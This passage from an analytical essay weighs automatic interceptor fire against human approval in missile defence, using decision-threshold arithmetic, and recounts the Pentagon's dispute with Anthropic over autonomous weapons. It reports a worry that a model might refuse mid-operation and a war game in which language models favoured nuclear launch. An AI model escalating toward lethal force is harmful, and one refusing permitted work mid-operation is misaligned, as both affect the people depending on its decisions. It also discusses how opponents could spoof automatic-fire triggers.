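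About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The treaty's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A binding text in 2028 looks unlikely because the same countries will again be deciding by consensus.

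Even the strictest mainstream proposal would probably allow automatic missile defence. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called in August for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than incoming missiles or infrastructure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026). They also want to ban weapons whose operators cannot foresee the outcome after deployment. The Red Cross would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons but not ban them.

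The ban on unpredictable weapons could still affect missile defence. A battery that may fire only at tracks above Mach 5, in a closed area and for the next ten minutes, is fairly predictable even if nobody knows which missile will arrive. A battery that classifies targets as hostile with a trained network, with no limits on speed or place, is much less predictable. The same limits that make approval of a raid or zone safer would also make that approval easier to defend in Geneva.

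### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

At an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026, General Guetlein described a plan for Golden Dome to be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as a threat grows. The plan combines several of these designs in one system. It is reasonable because the greater danger shifts from false alarms in peacetime, when almost everything in the sky is harmless, to delay in a mass attack.

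Gopalaswamy and Dant compare this to a slider. They ask who moves it, which engagements the system would not take on by itself, and what it would do with a track that could be a launch or a cloud of debris. They point out that governments settled similar questions about nuclear weapons through doctrine and law, not software.

A regional commander with a continuous satellite picture is probably the best compromise between judgement and speed. A president or defence secretary has intelligence about the enemy's intentions but may take minutes to reach, while a battery crew can act in seconds but sees only its own part of the sky. Software is faster still, but letting it determine when human permission is no longer needed would leave the most important decision to a machine. If the regional commander needs 60 seconds to order automatic fire, the defender in the worked example still has more than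 a minute and a half left for the raid. An orbital interceptor that allows 90 seconds for the whole decision would leave only 30 seconds.

A surprise attack is the hardest case for a slider. It would arrive while the system was still in its peacetime setting, with no period of rising tension in which to change it. An opponent who understood the arrangement would give no warning before the launch. The setting could then change only after the satellites had detected the first missiles, and changing it would use some of the time available for shooting them down.

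The number of interceptors in orbit also limits how far the slider can move towards human control. In the earlier estimate, keeping one interceptor within reach of a launch took about 320 interceptors if permission was given beforehand, but about 2,000 if somebody took 90 seconds to decide. If the United States bought 320 and kept a person in the loop in peacetime, an interceptor would be within reach of only about one launch in six, leaving the rest to the later layers of the defence. Guetlein's promise of full human control therefore depends on how many interceptors Congress pays for, as well as on the software.

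The evidence used to move the slider will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the pattern of launches and radar tracks that triggers automatic fire appears by accident once a year, and a real mass attack comes once in 50 years. Then only about one switch to automatic fire in 51 would be a response to a real attack. The system has to be safe in the other 50 cases, so it should not fire at anything merely because the setting has changed.

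An opponent could also produce the pattern deliberately. It can fire cheap rockets if the rule depends on the number of launches, and jamming or false signals may be enough if the rule depends on radar tracks. The opponent might want to use up interceptors. Because only one interceptor is in reach on average, a single decoy rocket that drew an automatic shot could open a gap for the missile behind it. The opponent might also want to provoke a mistake, such as an attack on a rocket carrying a satellite, which looks much like a missile while its engine is burning.

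A commander can make the switch harder to exploit by requiring different kinds of evidence and limiting what the switch permits. For example, automatic fire might require a commander's order and infrared satellites detecting at least ten launches from enemy territory within two minutes. The system might then fire only at tracks above Mach 5 that are heading for a defended area, and automatic fire might end after 15 minutes unless the commander renews it. An opponent could still trigger it, but only by launching ten real rockets, which is expensive and could start the war the opponent wanted to avoid.

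This rule would also leave the defence in its peacetime setting against an attack with nine missiles. One operator with local radar would then have about 13 seconds to understand each missile. A lower threshold would help against small attacks but make the switch easier to trigger. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what happens if the satellites detect ten launches and the commander doesn't answer.

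## Does the shortage of time justify letting a machine fire?

A shortage of time can justify letting a machine launch an interceptor, but only if a mistaken shot would do little harm or the evidence of an attack is very strong. It does not justify letting a machine retaliate with nuclear weapons, because a mistake would be catastrophic and waiting usually does far less harm. The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about a hypothetical hypersonic attack, although a language model would probably add little to the interception.

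### The argument from time

The case for automatic fire has four steps:

1. An attack leaves less time than a person needs to judge whether to fire.
2. A decision that comes too late is a failed defence.
3. The target is a missile, not a person.
4. Therefore, the machine should fire.

Whether a person has enough time depends on the attack. With local radar, one operator has about three seconds to understand each of 20 gliders that arrive together, but 154 seconds for a glider that arrives alone. Even in a large raid, a commander has time to approve the engagement as a whole.

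A defender who decides too late misses one chance to intercept but may have others. If an interceptor in orbit doesn't fire while the rocket is burning, others could in principle intercept the glider during its glide or final dive. Those later chances are limited today because hardly any interceptor can reach a glider in mid-flight.

The claim about the target is the weakest, because it assumes that the machine has identified it correctly. Patriot crews in Iraq believed they were shooting at missiles, but their interceptors killed three friendly aircrew. The claim is much safer for tracks above Mach 5, although false tracks can be that fast too.

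Even if all three claims are true, they show only that a person can't decide in time, which doesn't mean the machine decides well. To justify letting it fire, we would also need evidence that its mistakes would do less harm than the missiles it would stop.

### The firing threshold

Suppose *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *C* is the cost of a wrong shot, and *L* is the loss from not firing at a real missile. Firing costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and holding fire costs *pL*. Firing is the better choice when:

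*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

Only the ratio of *C* to *L* matters, so the units are arbitrary. The values below are illustrative.

| Decision | *C* | *L* | Fire if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot in empty space | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Wrong shot has a one-in-ten chance of hitting an airliner | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Wrong shot would hit an airliner | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The same, if the defender counts deaths it causes ten times as heavily | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
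| Nuclear retaliation | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the earlier example with 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, 20% of alarms were real. That rate would justify a shot into empty space, but not a shot that would destroy an airliner if the alarm were false.

The formula does not include time. A short deadline doesn't make a wrong shot less harmful, so it doesn't lower the threshold for firing. It only limits how much evidence people and sensors can collect. Waiting is usually better than deciding while there is time to spare, so the rule applies at the last moment when a launch would still be useful.

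The formula also assumes that the interceptor never misses. If it hits with probability *h*, firing prevents only part of the expected loss, and the threshold rises to *C*/(*C* + *hL*). With a 65% chance of a hit, the threshold goes from 1% to 1.5% in empty space, and from 50% to 61% where a wrong shot would hit an airliner.

Comparing the same losses shows when a human check is worth the delay. Suppose 20% of alarms are real, and a person with separate information accepts every real alarm and rejects nine out of ten false ones.

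| Response to each alarm | Average cost in empty space (*C* = 10) | Average cost near airliners (*C* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| The machine always fires | 8 | 800 |
| A person checks in time | 0.8 | 80 |
| The person is always too late, so nobody fires | 200 | 200 |

The shortage of time is a good reason for automatic fire in empty space, but not near airliners. In empty space, a human check does more harm than good if it comes too late more than about 4% of the time. Near airliners, even a person who never answers in time is better than a machine that always fires. A machine that followed the threshold would hold fire there, with an average loss of 200, which is still worse than a timely human check.

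### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, to accept "all lawful uses" of its technology. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

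In early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company offered an exception for missile defence.

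An Anthropic spokesman said it was "patently false" that Amodei wanted officials to seek permission. The spokesman said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. In February, Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

Michael has told the story in several ways. On the All-In podcast, as SecurityWeek reported, he recalled Anthropic simply agreeing to an exception for the hypersonic case. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had said "maybe that's an exception" but wanted a call each time, and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. In a declaration to the California court, he dated the meeting to 4 December and said the Pentagon would have had to call "in real time". In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence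 official describes an intercontinental ballistic missile instead, and the article apparently places the meeting in January.

The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. This supports Anthropic's account of the written terms but doesn't establish what Amodei said in person. Both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defence in some form. They disagree about whether permission would have been given in advance or would have required a call, which would be unworkable in a 90-second engagement.

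However, a missed call could not have switched Claude off. The court accepted that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut down a model it had delivered. A more realistic danger was that the model itself would refuse. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael worried about this happening in the middle of an operation.

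His better argument was that a list of exceptions can't cover everything a military might need over 20 years. But "all lawful uses" would not exclude unreliable ones, since the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

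The firing threshold may justify allowing an unreliable model to help with missile defence but not with other autonomous weapons, even if this seems inconsistent. Weaker evidence is acceptable when a mistake would be less serious. The exception therefore applies only to shots where a mistake would have minor consequences.

### Is a shot in space low-risk?

Michael argued that an autonomous shot in space would be low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". This assumes that the rocket is a weapon, although an orbiting interceptor is very unlikely to hit an airliner. He also pointed out that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what the target was, and a person watching a screen for a few seconds would indeed add little.

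Suppose a country launches 100 peaceful rockets a year and makes a surprise attack with a single missile once in 100 years. That is 10,000 peaceful launches for each attack. If the software recognises every attack and uses launch notices and known launch sites to dismiss all but one in 1,000 peaceful launches, it raises ten false alarms for each real one. An alarm then has a 9% chance of being real.

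At that probability, firing is the better choice under the rule if *C*, the harm from a wrong shot, is 10. If the rocket might be carrying astronauts, or if destroying it might start a war, *C* could easily be 1,000 or more, and holding fire is better. Michael's conclusion is much stronger for a mass attack, since dozens of simultaneous launches towards the United States would be very hard to explain as peaceful.

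His other example was a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base while soldiers sleep. Waiting for a person to decide could cost lives, but friendly drones and helicopters also use bases, as the confusion at Tower 22 showed. The laser would need a reliable way to recognise them, or would have to operate only when none were allowed to fly.

### The outcome so far

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to exclude it from Pentagon contracts.

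In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering unreliable products even if the supplier has no hostile intent.

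Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely in late November, though the government opposes one. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

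Replacing Anthropic has not settled the underlying question. Michael said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Yet OpenAI published principles in July saying that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Whether an automatic interceptor counts as such a system depends on the definition, but it probably does under the one negotiators use in Geneva.

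### What would a language model add?

Michael told Pirate Wires that Golden Dome might use AI to tell a decoy from a missile and to choose a weapon for a given trajectory. A small trained network is better suited than a language model to identifying decoys from sensor measurements, and an ordinary optimisation program can choose the interceptor. Michael cited no test in which a language model did either job better.

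Slowness alone does not rule out a language model. If it took five seconds to answer, the earlier estimate of how many orbital interceptors are needed when permission is given beforehand would rise from about 320 to about 340. A defender might accept the extra interceptors in return for much better decisions, but would first need evidence that the decisions were better.

Reliability is the larger obstacle. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the appeals court hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If the danger that Claude might refuse during an operation justifies excluding it from military systems, that danger is an even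 better reason to keep every current language model out of the last 90 seconds before a shot.

A language model could be more useful before an attack, when people have time to check its work. It could compare launch notices with intelligence reports, help engineers write simulations, or search draft engagement rules for situations they don't cover. The resulting rules can run on much simpler software. Amodei lists modelling, simulation and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses.

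### Objections to automatic interception

An automatic interceptor might hit a satellite by mistake. Software can exclude satellites whose orbits are catalogued, and a rule can require that the target rose from enemy territory in the last few minutes. These safeguards should protect most satellites already in orbit, but not a satellite still on its way up.

An opponent could also use decoys to draw shots. The firing threshold includes a penalty only for wrong shots, but every shot uses up an interceptor. If the defender has one interceptor left, and *s* is the chance that an equally dangerous missile will need it later, firing now makes sense only if *p* is greater than *s*. In the earlier example with six decoys of a new type, an object labelled "missile" had a 24% chance of being real. That would justify firing if *s* were 10%, but not if it were 50%.

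Putting a person in charge of each shot would not solve this, because a hurried operator can't distinguish decoys any better than the sensors can. But software can't calculate *s* from a radar track, because *s* depends on how many missiles the enemy has and what the enemy wants. Intelligence staff have to estimate it beforehand and update it as the war develops.

Escalation is a more serious objection. If an interceptor destroyed a peaceful rocket, the country that launched it might believe a war had begun. But a missile that gets through also causes escalation, and stopping it leaves the defender's leaders under less pressure to retaliate immediately. That reply is convincing for a mass attack, but much less so for a single unexplained launch.

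The argument that humans have too little time to decide could also be applied to weapons that target people. A commander facing a drone swarm, an artillery crew or a fast boat may also have only seconds. Michael appears to reject the distinction that would limit the argument to missile defence. He wrote in an email to Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web (2026). He has a point about hardware, since the SM-6 can attack ships as well as missiles. But he can't then use the low risk of a shot in space to justify autonomy for all weapons.

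Pentagon officials have also given different accounts of their aims. The department's chief spokesman said in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, while Michael said he needed a partner to work with him on them. He added that the military was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

That approach is sensible if the limits cover the target and the place as well as the time available. Armed forces have used automatic air defences for decades without letting most other weapons fire automatically, so the practice will not inevitably spread. A rule that permits automatic fire only at tracks above Mach 5 would exclude soldiers and boats. Contract terms offer weaker protection, because a supplier may be unable to tell whether the customer follows them.

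### Buying time instead

Defenders can also reduce the shortage of time. In the worked example, a radar aircraft increased the time budget from 179 to 322 seconds, and tracking the glider from launch over 2,000 km increased it to 693.

Extra time can reverse the case for automatic fire. Suppose human checks come too late in 10% of engagements in empty space. With the losses used above, relying on a person then leads to an average loss of about 21, compared with 8 for a machine that always fires. If earlier detection cuts late checks to 1%, the average loss when relying on a person falls to about 3, below the machine's 8.

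Earlier detection can't help with intercepting a missile while its rocket is burning, because satellites can't detect a missile before its launch. The United States could buy about 2,000 orbital interceptors to allow a 90-second decision, or plan to intercept later in the flight. Both options are expensive, and an interceptor for the glide phase may not be ready until 2035. Satellites also take years to deploy, and an enemy could jam or attack them. Until better options exist, automatic fire under narrow rules is reasonable against a large raid, but the deadline is partly a result of what governments have chosen to buy.

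### Why automatic retaliation is different

An interceptor can stop a missile before it lands, but a nuclear strike launched in response generally can't, and it would kill enormous numbers of people. The harm from a wrong decision, *C*, is therefore far greater for a nuclear strike.

The loss from waiting, *L*, is only the disadvantage of retaliating later. It excludes the damage the incoming missile will do, because retaliation doesn't prevent that, so *L* is usually lower than it might seem. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines at sea can still respond after an attack. A country that expects to lose most of its weapons on the ground has more reason to hurry, but even if *L* is 1,000 and *C* is a million, the threshold is 99.9%.

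Nobody could demonstrate that a warning system meets this standard. If a real attack came once in 100 years, the system would have to raise a false alarm no more than about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can't test for an error that rare, especially when an opponent may be trying to cause it.

The best argument for automatic retaliation is deterrence. An attacker would have less reason to try to kill a country's leaders before they could respond if a machine would retaliate without them. But submarines and a clear human line of succession provide much of the same deterrence, without the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war by mistake.

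Setting rules in advance also works less well for retaliation than for defence. People can sensibly decide beforehand to shoot at any missile heading for a city. But how to retaliate depends on who attacked, what they hit, and whether the war can still be stopped, and leaders can't settle all of that in advance.

France, the United Kingdom, China and the United States have all said they would require human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In February 2026 a senior American defence official told The Washington Post that this remained Pentagon policy, and that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI. These commitments are valuable, but outsiders can't easily verify them, and Russia is not among the four.

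Human approval may also mean little if the person relies on a machine's advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a war game at King's College London in which many of the best-known language models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, soon favoured a nuclear launch. A war game is weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, but Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, argues that such advice could influence a leader's decision to fire.

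Automatic interception could also affect the leader's judgement. If satellites raised a false alarm and interceptors launched in response, officials might take the launches as confirmation of an attack, even though the alarm and the launches came from the same data. Before considering retaliation, the leader would need evidence from a different source, such as radar or confirmed explosions on the ground.
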